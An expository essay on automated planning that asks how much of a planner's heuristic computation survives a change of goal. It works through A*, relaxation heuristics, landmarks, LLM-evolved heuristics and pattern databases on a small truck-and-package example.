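# Can a planner be separated from its goal? Evidence from automated planning

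## The question and the parts of a planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. A user describes the situation, the available actions and the goal. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) list logistics, scheduling, robotics and formal verification as applications. Much of the research concerns domain-independent planners, which contain no knowledge of trucks, robots or any other subject until a user supplies a description. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) writes that such a planner must deal with any problem that fits its model of states and actions.

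The goal is one field in that description, and a user can replace it and get plans for the new goal without changing the program's code. But most of a planner's speed comes from heuristics, functions that estimate the distance from a given state to the goal, and an estimate for one goal is generally wrong for another. The question is therefore how much of the work that makes a planner efficient carries over from goal to goal. The answer bears on a proposal in AI safety to align a trained system by giving its internal search a new goal, but the question is first about planners, which are programs that anyone can inspect.

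### Two senses of separation

"The planner is separate from its goal" can mean two things. Separation at the interface means that the goal is an input that a user can change without changing anything else. Separation in the computation means that most of the work done for the old goal remains useful for the new one. For example, a road atlas is useful for any destination, but a sheet of turn-by-turn directions is useful for only one. A program that prints such directions on request is separate from the destination at the interface, but not in the computation if it has to survey the roads again for each request.

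The interface question has a yes-or-no answer, but the computational question is a matter of degree. The natural measure is the goal-change effort, meaning the computation, memory or training needed to regain earlier performance when the goal changes but the actions, variables and starting situation stay the same. A planner that still finds plans after the change, but explores a hundred times as many states, has not regained its earlier performance. Planner and goal are computationally separable if the goal-change effort is a small fraction of the effort needed to prepare for the new goal from scratch. If the two are about equal, changing the goal amounts to starting again.

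The definition includes memory because a planner can use more of it to run faster. A planner that stored the distance from every state to every possible goal could switch goals instantly, but it would need a lot of storage. The definition includes training because some systems learn their heuristics. Geffner contrasts solvers, which compute an answer for each input from a model and need no training, with learners, which derive a function from data or experience beforehand. A new goal can require a lot of computation in either kind of system, at run time for a solver and during training for a learner.

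### From the General Problem Solver to PDDL

Researchers have wanted to write a planning method once and supply the subject matter later since almost the beginning of the field. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which compared the current object with the desired one, picked out the most important difference, looked up an operator that affects differences of that kind, and set up the operator's own conditions as subgoals. They justified the word "general" by the "factorization of problem-solving heuristics from subject matter". But GPS needed a table linking differences to operators. For symbolic logic they supplied the table themselves, with six kinds of difference and twelve rules of inference, and also ranked the differences by difficulty. They remarked that a program to infer the table from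 the rules would not be hard to write. STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot that moved about and rearranged objects, did not need such a table. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, explained that each operator came with a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The program tried to prove the goal from the current facts, treated the unfinished proof as the "difference", and picked operators whose effects would let the proof continue. In 1998 the organisers of a planning competition published PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, as a common notation for problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wanted it to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning the kinds of facts there are and what the actions do. They deliberately left out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals.

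The rows of the GPS table were kinds of difference, such as "a variable appears in one expression but not in the other". No row mentioned a particular theorem, so the same table served every theorem in the logic. The table was specific to the domain but goal-agnostic, meaning that its makers compiled it without reading the goal and it held for any goal in the domain. The unfinished proof in STRIPS, by contrast, belongs to one goal and one state of the world. Fikes and Nilsson's program determined which operators were relevant by itself, but it had to do so again for every goal.

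PDDL separates the goal from the actions about as cleanly as possible at the interface. A domain definition holds the actions, and a separate problem definition holds the objects, the initial situation and the goal. In the manual's example, a briefcase can carry things between home and office, and the problem asks for the briefcase and a dictionary to be at the office and the paycheck at home. To have the paycheck at the office instead, a user edits one line. Ghallab and colleagues noted that most planners also need advice to plan efficiently, and they expected almost every planner to require some extension of the notation to express it.

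### A planning task and a truck

Many current planners translate PDDL into a more compact form before they start. In the version that Gestrin and Seipp use, a planning task is a tuple $\Pi = \langle V, A, s_0, s_\star \rangle$ with four parts:

- $V$ is a finite set of variables, each with a finite set of possible values. A state gives every variable a value.
- $A$ is a set of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects, both of which assign values to some of the variables, and a positive cost.
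- $s_0$ is the initial state.
- $s_\star$ is the goal, a partial assignment: it fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open.

An action is applicable in a state that agrees with its preconditions. Applying it gives the affected variables their new values and leaves the others unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts in $s_0$ and ends in a state that agrees with $s_\star$ on every variable to which $s_\star$ assigns a value. Each action must be applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. This form specifies the goal separately, in $s_\star$, so the goal can change while $V$ and $A$ stay the same.

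A small task illustrates most of what follows. Three locations, A, B and C, lie in a line, and roads connect A to B and B to C. A truck starts at A and a package at C. The truck can drive to a neighbouring location, load the package if both are in the same place, and unload it at the truck's current location. Every action has a cost of 1. Two variables describe the state: the truck's location (A, B or C) and the package's location (A, B, C or in the truck). This gives 3 × 4 = 12 states, and there are ten actions, made up of four drives, three loads and three unloads.

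A conjunctive goal is a list of facts that must all hold at the end. It either specifies a value for a variable or leaves that variable open, so there are four options for the truck and five for the package. That gives 20 goals, counting the empty one, which every state satisfies. Goals already outnumber states in this example, and the gap widens quickly. With $n$ two-valued variables, there are $2^n$ states and $3^n$ conjunctive goals. Ten variables give 1,024 states and 59,049 goals; twenty give about a million states and about 3.5 billion goals. Preparing separately for each goal becomes impractical well before listing all the states does.

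We compare three of the twenty goals. "Package at A" takes 6 actions: drive to B, drive to C, load, drive to B, drive to A, unload. "Package at B" takes 5, because the truck can stop one location earlier. "Truck at C" takes 2. The table lists each state in the plan for "package at A", in order, with the fewest actions needed to reach each of the three goals from that state.

| Truck | Package | To "package at A" | To "package at B" | To "truck at C" |
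|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| B | C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | in truck | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | in truck | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | in truck | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A | A | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The values in the three columns fall together for the first two drives, because all these goals require the truck to go to C. They then diverge, because the last two actions achieve "package at A" but lead away from "package at B".

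### Where the search reads the goal

A planner that has no such table must search, and the standard way of organising the search is older than STRIPS. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced the algorithm A\* for finding a cheapest path through a graph, a set of nodes with priced connections between them. For planning, the nodes are states and the connections are actions. A\* ranks each node $n$ by

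$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost from $n$ to a goal node. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Mark the start node "open" and calculate its $f$.
2. Select the open node with the smallest $f$. Break ties in favour of a goal node.
3. If the selected node is a goal node, stop. Stored pointers lead back along the path.
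4. Otherwise mark the node "closed", generate its successors and calculate $f$ for each. Mark as open every successor that is not closed, reopen any closed one whose $f$ has dropped, and return to step 2.

The planner uses the goal in the tie-breaking rule, the test of step 3, and $h$. The goal does not affect the generation of successors, which depends only on the actions, or $g$, which depends only on the path from the start. The test and the tie-breaking rule are trivial to update because each only compares a state with the goal, so $h$ is the only part that might be hard to update.

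The notation partly hides a heuristic's dependence on the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael first write the cost of an optimal path as a function of two nodes, then take the minimum over all goal nodes and, for simplicity, write the result as a function of one. Planning papers have mostly kept the short form, writing $h(s)$ for $h(s, s_\star)$ and omitting the second argument because it is fixed.

How hard it is to change that second argument depends on where the estimate comes from. The 1968 paper uses the example of a road map, with the straight-line distance between cities as the estimate. Changing the destination then takes almost no work, because the cities' coordinates stay the same and the program puts a different pair into the same formula. The paper also proves that A\* finds a lowest-cost path whenever $h$ never overestimates the true remaining cost, a property that planning researchers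 call admissibility. Setting $h$ to zero everywhere satisfies this condition for every goal, so it gives a goal-agnostic heuristic, but one that doesn't guide the search. The useful cases lie between these two, and most planning tasks have no equivalent of the straight-line distance.

Greedy best-first search ignores $g$ and always expands the state with the smallest $h$. It no longer guarantees an optimal plan, but it is often much faster. It also depends more on the goal, because $h$ alone determines the search order.

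In the truck task, the goal is an input and easy to swap, but the search becomes less efficient if the heuristic isn't changed too. Suppose greedy search keeps using the exact distances to "package at A" after the goal test is switched to "package at B". It selects ten of the twelve states, whereas with the exact distances to the new goal it would select six, the last of them the goal. It follows the package to A, selects all three states in which the package is there, and only then returns to the state in which the truck dropped the package at B. It still finds the shortest plan, but A\* with no guidance ($h = 0$) selects only six states on this task, so the old heuristic is worse than none. The old heuristic also loses its guarantee, because it puts the initial state at distance 6 when the true distance is now 5.

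Larger planners divide the labour in the same way. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a planner that won its track of the 2004 planning competition and that researchers still extend. To save effort, its heuristic estimates the distance to the goal only for states the planner expands, not for every state it generates. On one satellite-scheduling task, the planner estimated distances for 67,597 states and added 107,233,381 to its list of candidates. Nearly all of those additions were goal-free operations, and every path recorded among them is valid whatever the goal. But the choice of candidates still depended on the goal, because the heuristic determined which states the planner expanded. A different goal might have needed a quite different set of candidates.

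Fast Downward also reads the goal before the search begins. It builds a causal graph, which records how changes in one variable depend on others, and then deletes every variable that has no bearing on the goal. In the truck task, the package depends on the truck, because loading requires the truck to be in the right place, while the truck depends on nothing. Given the goal "truck at C", the program therefore discards the package and all loading and unloading, which leaves three states and four actions. If the goal then changes to "package at A", the program has to compile the task again, because the compiled version no longer includes the package. This dependence on the goal adds little computing time. According to Helmert, compilation always takes less time than the translation from PDDL, and search takes longer than compilation on all but the most trivial tasks.

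The work needed to change a planner's goal therefore depends mostly on its heuristic, and it differs for the heuristic's code and for the numbers that code produces. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as Heuristic Search*, built planners that extract a heuristic automatically from the description of a task, whereas earlier programs for Rubik's Cube or the 24-Puzzle were specialised solvers. Good extraction code is slow to write, and Gestrin and Seipp note that some of the best-known heuristics each took years. Their own heuristics came from an evolutionary search in which large language models rewrote C++ programs, and the best of them solved more tasks in eight unseen domains than the strongest hand-made competitor. All this code works unchanged for a new goal because it accepts any task, but the numbers cannot be reused unless the code computes them in a form that more than one goal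 can use.

Fast Downward's own causal graph heuristic is partly of that form. For each variable $v$ it estimates the cost of changing the value from $d$ to $d'$, including the changes needed in other variables along the way, and it adds up these costs over the variables that the goal mentions:

$$h(s) = \sum_{v \text{ in the goal}} \text{cost}_v\big(s(v),\, s_\star(v)\big).$$

The goal determines which terms to add, and each term concerns a pair of values. In the truck task's initial state, the program computes a cost of 3 for getting the package from C into the truck, 5 for getting it to B and 6 for getting it to A. It finds all of these in one pass, because computing the cost to every value of a variable takes little more effort than computing the cost to one. Switching from "package at A" to "package at B" in that state then only requires reading a different entry. Covering all twelve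 states and all twenty goals of the task would take 57 such numbers, compared with 240 for an exact table. Nine of the 57 are for the truck, and the other 48 are for the package, sixteen for each of the truck's three positions.

The saving reduces accuracy. For the goal "package at B and truck at C", the sum from the initial state is 5 + 2 = 7, although 6 actions are enough, because the sum counts the truck's trip to C as if the delivery had not already taken it there. Fast Downward starts from the variables in the goal and computes only what they require, rather than building the full set of 57. After a run with the goal "truck at C", it would therefore hold no information about the package.

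## Heuristics computed by ignoring constraints

The causal graph heuristic adds up costs between pairs of values, and the goal determines which pairs. Most other heuristics that planners extract from a task description come from a relaxation, an easier version of the task that drops some of its constraints. The planner uses the cost of solving the relaxed task to estimate the cost of solving the real one. The relaxed task includes the goal, so the planner has to use the goal at some point, but anything it computes before then stays valid for a new goal.

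### Facts that stay true

Most actions make some facts true and others false. Driving from A to B makes "truck at B" true and "truck at A" false. The delete relaxation ignores the effects that make facts false, so facts stay true once they become true. If the truck drives from A to B and then to C, it is at all three places at once in the relaxed task. Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the cost of an optimal relaxed plan is never higher than that of an optimal real plan, which makes it an admissible heuristic.

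In the truck task, the shortest relaxed plan for "package at A" has 4 actions: drive to B, drive to C, load, unload at A. The truck doesn't need to return to A because the relaxed task still counts it as being there after it drives away. The shortest relaxed plan for "package at B" also has 4 actions and differs only in the last one. The shortest real plans have 6 and 5 actions. Their lengths differ because the return trip to A is one drive longer than the return trip to B, and the relaxation leaves out both trips.

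Finding the cheapest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on every task, and planners usually settle for an approximation. One property of the relaxation helps them. As Geffner explains, a relaxed plan for one fact followed by a relaxed plan for another achieves both, because the second plan cannot undo the work of the first. A planner can therefore estimate costs fact by fact and combine them afterwards. Bonet and Geffner do this for a state $s$ as follows:

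1. Give every fact that holds in $s$ a cost of 0, and every other fact an infinite cost.
2. For each action whose preconditions all have finite costs, combine those costs and add 1 for the action itself. If the result is below the current cost of a fact that the action makes true, lower that fact's cost to the result.
3. Repeat step 2 until no cost changes.

The resulting costs $c_s(p)$ satisfy

$$c_s(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ holds in } s,\\ \min\limits_{a \text{ adds } p} \big[\,1 + c_s(\text{pre}(a))\,\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

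The additive heuristic combines the costs of several facts by summing them, and the maximum heuristic takes the largest. Each treats the goal in the same way as it treats preconditions:

$$h_{\text{add}}(s) = \sum_{p \in s_\star} c_s(p), \qquad h_{\max}(s) = \max_{p \in s_\star} c_s(p).$$

The table gives the costs for the truck task, first from the initial state and then after the truck has driven to B.

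| Fact | Additive, initial state | Maximum, initial state | Additive, truck now at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck at B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck at C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Package at C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Package in truck | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Package at A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Package at B | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Loading at C requires the truck to be at C (cost 2) and the package to be at C (cost 0), so "package in truck" costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Unloading at A costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and unloading at B costs 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The additive cost for B counts the drive from A to B twice, once as a condition for unloading and once as part of the trip to C. The maximum heuristic counts only the higher-cost precondition and gives 4 for both deliveries.

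The additive heuristic can overestimate because it double counts. For "package at B and truck at C" it gives 7 instead of 6, as the causal graph heuristic did. The maximum heuristic gives 4 and never overestimates, but it is a much weaker guide because it ignores every goal fact except the one with the highest estimate. In Gestrin and Seipp's tests on 720 competition tasks, greedy search solved 352 with the additive heuristic and 153 with the maximum heuristic.

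None of the three steps uses the goal, which appears only in the final sum or maximum. Keyder and Geffner (2008) write the additive heuristic as the cost of a single "dummy" fact that stands for the whole goal, so only the definition of that fact changes with the goal.

### One table for all goals, but from one state

The seven costs in the first column are enough to estimate the distance from the initial state to any of the task's twenty goals. They stay the same when the goal changes, but driving to B changes five of them. A search that moves forward from the initial state must therefore recompute the table at every state it evaluates. Bonet and Geffner found that their forward planners HSP and HSP2 spent more than 80% of their time recomputing the heuristic. On the 15-Puzzle, the planners generated fewer than a thousand states per second, while a specialised program generated several hundred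 thousand per second on the larger 24-Puzzle.

Such a planner discards each table after use, so it has no stored heuristic to lose when the goal changes. Evaluating the next state for the new goal takes the usual amount of computation. The planner could instead keep the tables. In the truck task, twelve tables of seven numbers each would cover every state and every goal with 84 numbers, compared with 240 for exact distances. Larger tasks would need much more memory. Fast Downward evaluated 67,597 states on the satellite task described earlier, and if that task had a thousand facts, the tables would hold nearly 68 million numbers, many of them for states that are of no use for the new goal.

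Bonet and Geffner also built a planner, HSPr, that uses one table of costs for a whole search. It computes the costs once, from the initial state $s_0$, and then searches backward from the goal. Each node in this search is a set of subgoals, the facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work. To step back over an action, HSPr removes the subgoals that the action achieves and adds the action's preconditions. It may only use actions that delete none of the subgoals. The estimate for a set is the sum of its facts' costs in the table, and the search ends when it reaches a set that holds in $s_0$.

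For "package at A", the first step back replaces the goal with "truck at A" and "package in truck", which cost 0 + 3 = 3. Along the shortest plan, the estimates are 4, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, 0, while the true costs are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Recomputing the table in a forward search is slow, but it corrects earlier errors. The estimates along the same plan are then 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which are exact from the third state on.

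Bonet and Geffner's experiments showed both effects. HSPr generated nodes six to seven times faster than HSP2 and took about a quarter of the time on a set of logistics tasks. It also solved a 15-Puzzle that HSP2 did not. But it solved only three of six Tower of Hanoi tasks and one of three tyre-changing tasks, while HSP2 solved all nine. Besides the uncorrected errors, HSPr had a problem with impossible sets of subgoals, such as one with the truck at both A and C. It removes many of these with a list of mutexes, pairs of facts that can never hold together. A more thorough search for mutexes let it solve all three tyre-changing tasks but made it several times slower on logistics.

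HSPr's cost table and list of mutexes depend on the actions and the initial state, so both remain valid when the goal changes. A change of initial state invalidates the table. Reusing the table for a new goal saves very little time, though, because HSPr builds it in one pass, the same computation that HSP2 repeats at every state. That pass took on the order of a millisecond on the 15-Puzzle. On a hard task, the backward search takes far longer, and it has to be rerun for a new goal because it starts from the goal.

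Bonet and Geffner also describe a planner by Refanidis and Vlahavas that does the reverse, computing costs backward from the goal and then searching forward. Its cost table remains valid if the start changes, but not if the goal changes. The table is also harder to build, because a goal usually covers many states. "Package at A" covers three, one for each position of the truck, and the planner has to fill in such missing details before building the table.

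Planning graphs have the same asymmetry as HSPr. Graphplan, Blum and Furst's 1995 planner, builds alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer holds the facts of the initial state, and each later fact layer holds everything that might be true one step later, with marks on pairs that exclude each other. Graphplan can build a layer without the goal, but it uses the goal to decide when to stop. It stops at the first layer that contains all the goal facts with no two marked as exclusive, then searches backward through the layers for a plan and adds more layers if it finds none. If the goal changes, the finished layers remain correct, though a more distant goal needs more of them. The backward search has to start again. Bonet and Geffner showed that the graph amounts to a refined maximum heuristic, in which the cost of a set of facts is the number of the first layer that contains the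 set without a conflict.

### Relaxed plans and preferred actions

The fact costs do not say which actions to take. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, obtain this information by running Graphplan on the relaxed task. Without deletions, no facts exclude each other, so the backward search never has to revise a choice and takes only polynomial time. At each state, their planner FF does the following:

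1. Put the facts of the current state in layer 0 and add layers until every goal fact has appeared.
2. Work back from the last layer. For each goal fact, select an action that adds it, preferring one with easy preconditions.
3. Treat the preconditions of the selected actions as new goals in earlier layers, and skip any fact that an already selected action provides.
4. Return the number of selected actions as the estimate.

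From the truck task's initial state, "truck at B" appears in layer 1, "truck at C" in layer 2, "package in truck" in layer 3 and both deliveries in layer 4. For "package at B", FF selects one unloading, one loading and two drives. It counts the drive to B once, so it gives 4, while the additive heuristic gives 5. The layer numbers are the values that the maximum heuristic uses, so the first step uses the goal only to determine when to stop, while steps 2 to 4 depend on it throughout.

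FF repeats all four steps at every state, so a new goal adds no work per state. Before the search, it lists the usable actions and links each one to its preconditions and effects, and this structure remains valid for a new goal. It also compares the goal facts in pairs to work out an order in which to achieve them. A new goal requires a new comparison, but Hoffmann and Nebel found that this took negligible time in all their experiments.

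The relaxed plan also indicates what to do next. Hoffmann and Nebel define an action as helpful if it is applicable now and adds a fact that the relaxed plan needs after its first step. If the truck is at B with the package on board, it can drive to A, drive to C or unload. Only driving to A is helpful for the goal "package at A", and only unloading is helpful for "package at B". At the start of the task, the relaxed plans for these two goals share three of their four actions, which fits the claim that heuristics depend on the environment and hardly on the goal. But once the truck is back at B with the package, the goals have no helpful action in common. FF's main search considers only helpful actions, so if the goal changed from A to B at this point, a list left over from the old goal would rule out unloading, which achieves the new goal immediately. FF avoids this because it derives a new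 list at each state as a by-product of the estimate.

### Landmarks

Some planners do carry goal-specific information through the whole search. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes LAMA, which won a track of the 2008 planning competition and combines a variant of the FF heuristic with landmarks. A landmark is a fact or combination of facts that must be true at some point in every plan. For both deliveries in the truck task, "truck at C" and "package in truck" are landmarks. LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks that a plan still has to achieve.

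Checking whether a fact is a landmark can be as hard as planning, so LAMA looks for those it can find quickly. It starts with a queue of the goal facts. For each landmark in the queue that does not hold initially, it finds all the actions that might achieve it for the first time. Any precondition that these actions all share must also be a landmark, and goes into the queue. LAMA also examines how single variables can change, because a value on every route to a landmark value is itself a landmark. The process ends when the queue is empty. To find the possible first achievers of a landmark, LAMA builds a relaxed planning graph without the actions that add that landmark, so it builds roughly one graph per landmark.

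The only action that achieves the goal "package at A" is unloading at A, which requires the package to be in the truck. The only action that could first put it there is loading at C, which requires the truck to be at C, and the truck can only get there through B. That gives four landmarks still to achieve. The goal "package at B" also has four, three of which are the same.

LAMA would still derive the shared landmarks again for the second goal, because it works back from the goal facts. A planner could avoid much of this repeated work by storing the landmarks of each fact. Any plan for a conjunction of facts is also a plan for each of them, so the landmarks of each fact are also landmarks of the conjunction. Like HSPr's cost table, this store would depend on the initial state but not on the goal. It would, however, miss landmarks that arise only from the combination of facts. LAMA's landmark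 orderings are less reusable, because one of its tests for a sensible order checks whether a fact belongs to the goal.

When a planner switches goals, finding the new landmarks is likely to be a small part of the work compared with finding the new plan. Evidence for this comes from research on goal recognition, in which a program observes some of an agent's actions and infers which of several candidate goals the agent is pursuing. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, extract landmarks for each candidate and measure how many the agent has already achieved, giving more weight to landmarks that few candidates share. Extraction takes a lot of computation in theory, but they found it efficient in practice. Their programs were substantially faster than earlier methods, including one described by Geffner that calls a planner twice for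 each candidate goal.

LAMA's search queues look like a bigger loss when the goal changes, because their rankings all depend on it, but LAMA discards them even when the goal stays the same. It keeps one queue of states for each heuristic and a second for states that it reached by preferred actions, which are similar to FF's helpful actions. Whenever an estimate improves on the best so far, LAMA takes the next thousand states from the preferred queues. Once it has a plan, it restarts from the initial state to look for a lower-cost one, because the old queues are full of states near the end of the first plan. Richter and Westphal report that restarting did notably better than every method they compared it with, including several that continued the old search. A fresh start can therefore be more useful than a large queue of half-explored states, at least when the aim is a better plan.

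LM-cut, which Helmert and Domshlak introduced in 2009, uses landmarks made of actions instead of facts. Each landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan. At every state, LM-cut computes fact costs as the maximum heuristic does and works back from the goal to find such a set. It adds the lowest action cost in the set to its estimate, subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the set, and repeats until the goal's cost is zero. The resulting estimate is never too high. For "package at A", LM-cut finds four sets with one action each: unloading at A, loading at C, driving to C and driving to B. The estimate is therefore 4, which is also the cost of the best relaxed plan.

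Each round of LM-cut begins at the goal, so a new goal requires new sets of actions. The planner computes new sets at every state anyway, so changing the goal adds no work, but each estimate takes a long time. In Gestrin and Seipp's tests, LM-cut solved 280 of the 720 tasks and ran out of time on 393. They point out that greedy search puts admissible heuristics at a disadvantage, because these heuristics are designed for finding optimal plans.

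### Heuristics that language models evolved

People designed all the heuristics above. Gestrin and Seipp's evolved programs show what an automatic search for fast heuristics does with the goal. Gestrin and Seipp ran the evolution eighteen times, for 320 rounds each. Nine runs began with a blind heuristic, which only distinguishes goal states from all others, and nine began with FF. In each round, one of three language models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 or MiMo-v2.5-pro) rewrote an existing C++ program, with up to four attempts to repair the result if it failed to compile or run. The system tested the new program on up to 100 training tasks from ten domains. A quarter of the score depended on how many tasks the program solved and the rest on how fast it solved them. An archive kept the best program for each combination of accuracy and speed, so a slow but accurate program could survive alongside a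 fast, crude one. The models cost an average of $16 to $33 per run, depending on how much reasoning they did.

The test set had 720 tasks from eight other domains, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. The best evolved program solved 368 tasks, while the additive heuristic, the strongest of 19 hand-made competitors, solved 352. Gestrin and Seipp argue that solving 16 more tasks is a bigger gain than it looks, because tasks at this level are much harder than typical ones. The winning program began as a blind heuristic and ended as a variant of FF. They take this as a sign that the models had memorised the FF algorithm.

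The published code shows where this program reads the goal. Before the search, it stores the goal facts, marks the variables in them and checks whether any two goal facts exclude each other. These steps would be quick to redo for a new goal. At each state, it computes additive costs for every reachable fact without using the goal, then extracts a relaxed plan backward from the goal facts. It adds penalties for unachieved goal facts and for variables that several actions in the relaxed plan change. It doubles the second penalty for variables in the goal.

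The best program that evolved from FF returns the same values as FF but saves time by stopping the cost computation once it has reached every goal fact. If the goal is "truck at C", it stops before assigning a cost to "package at A" or "package at B". Stopping early makes its cost table less reusable than the full table in the winning program, which would serve any goal from that state.

Two other evolved programs do most of their computation before the search, working from the goal. For each variable in the goal, the simpler program computes the shortest route from each possible value to the goal value, ignoring what the changes require of other variables. If the goal is "package at A", the distance is 1 from "in truck" and 2 from B or C. At each state the program looks up these distances, gives more weight to variables that depend on many others, and adds a point for each unmet precondition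 of the next step. The tables remain valid for any current or starting state, but a new goal value needs a new table. In the truck task, storing the distances between all pairs of values would take 25 numbers, 16 for the package and 9 for the truck. The program could then switch to any goal by looking up different entries.

The more elaborate program could not switch goals so easily. It refines its tables in up to three rounds, each time estimating the cost of an action's preconditions partly from the current tables for the other goal variables. Replacing one goal fact can therefore change the tables for the others. The program could keep the graphs of possible changes from which it builds the tables, because they do not depend on the goal.

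The next table compares the test results of these programs with those of some hand-made heuristics. Each heuristic also failed on 48 to 50 tasks because the translation from PDDL ran out of memory. The last row is for a heuristic that counts the goal facts that do not hold yet.

| Heuristic | Solved | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved variant of FF (winner) | 368 | 294 | 10 |
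| Evolved from FF, stops early | 352 | 309 | 9 |
| Additive | 352 | 314 | 4 |
| FF | 350 | 318 | 3 |
| Evolved, refined distance tables | 333 | 3 | 335 |
| Evolved, simple distance tables | 306 | 7 | 358 |
| Goal count | 334 | 2 | 336 |

The heuristics that compute new fact costs at every state mostly ran out of time. Those that only look things up evaluated states so quickly that they ran out of memory first. On these domains, under greedy search, goal counting solved 95% as many tasks as the additive heuristic, even though it needs no preparation for a new goal beyond reading it. The blind heuristic solved only 116 tasks.

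## Pattern databases and other abstraction heuristics

Gestrin and Seipp's simplest lookup program computed distances before the search, for one variable at a time, and ignored the rest of the task. A pattern database does the same for several variables together. Like other abstraction heuristics, it merges states that differ only in some details, solves the resulting smaller task completely, and uses the distances in that task as estimates for the original. A planner that uses FF or the additive heuristic computes new values for each state and then discards them, whereas a pattern database stays in memory for the whole search and often for many searches. Changing the goal can therefore waste a lot of earlier computation.

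### From variables to a stored table

Haslum, Botea and colleagues (2007), in *Domain-Independent Construction of Pattern Database Heuristics for Cost-Optimal Planning*, describe the construction for a general planner:

1. Choose a subset of the variables, called the pattern.
2. Delete all other variables from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions. The result is the projection of the task onto the pattern.
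3. Search backward from all abstract states that satisfy the projected goal, and record the distance of each abstract state on first reaching it.
4. Store the distances in a table with one entry per abstract state.

During the search, the planner drops the ignored variables from the current state and looks up the result in the table. As with the delete relaxation, every plan for the original task also works in the simpler one, so the heuristic is admissible. Each additional variable multiplies the size of the table by the number of values that variable can take.

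If the pattern for the truck task contains only the package, there are four abstract states. Driving doesn't change the abstract state, and loading and unloading no longer require the truck to be in the right place. The table lists the resulting distances for the three goals.

| Package | To "package at A" | To "package at B" | To "truck at C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| In truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
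| At B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

From C, either delivery needs only one loading and one unloading, so the estimate for the initial state is 2, while the true distances are 6 and 5. For "truck at C", the projection deletes the only goal condition, so every abstract state counts as a goal state and the heuristic is 0 everywhere, which makes it useless for guiding the search.

The abstract state space, meaning the four package positions and the actions that connect them, comes from the actions alone and remains valid for any goal, but the stored distances depend on the goal. If the goal changes from "package at A" to "package at B", the old table gives 2 for a package already at B and 0 for one still at A. The same pattern still suits some new goals. The package is a sensible variable for both deliveries, but for "truck at C" the planner needs the truck's location, which gives exact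 distances of 2, 1 and 0 for that goal and no information about either delivery.

A planner can also combine several databases. Taking the largest estimate is always safe. Adding the estimates is safe if no action changes variables in more than one of the patterns, because no action is then counted twice. In the truck task, driving changes only the truck's location, and loading and unloading change only the package's. For the goal "package at A and truck at C", the planner can therefore add 2 and 2 to get 4, which is still well below the true distance of 8. Given a collection of patterns, Haslum and colleagues use the largest sum that this rule allows:

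$$h(s) = \max_{S \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{P \in S} h_P(s),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the largest sets of patterns that the planner may add together. The rule mentions only actions, so $\mathcal{A}$ stays the same when the goal changes, although every $h_P$ may need a new table.

### The classic databases

*Pattern Databases* (Culberson and Schaeffer, 1998) introduced the method on the 15-Puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 frame with one empty square. The usual estimate of the moves remaining is the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its goal position. Culberson and Schaeffer built two databases, each for seven tiles and the empty square. Each had 518,918,400 one-byte entries and took less than an hour to compute on a 128-processor machine.

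They tested the databases with IDA\*, a variant of A\* that saves memory by running a series of depth-first searches with a rising limit on $f$. With the Manhattan distance alone, the program searched 36.3 billion nodes to solve 100 standard problems. Adding one database reduced this by a factor of 346, and adding the other by a factor of 437. The two together would have taken too much memory, but loading half of each reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 1,038. The speedup was much smaller because each lookup took longer than computing a Manhattan distance. The program ran about six times faster, or twelve times faster when it made fewer lookups per state.

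Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> reachable states. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) used one table for the eight corner pieces and two for six edge pieces each. The corner table had 88,179,840 entries, each edge table had 42,577,920, and all three fitted into 82 megabytes. Korf solved ten random cubes optimally, in 16 to 18 moves, which as far as Korf could determine nobody had done before. A search to 18 moves took less than four weeks with the tables, but would have taken more than 250 years on the same workstation with a version of the Manhattan distance.

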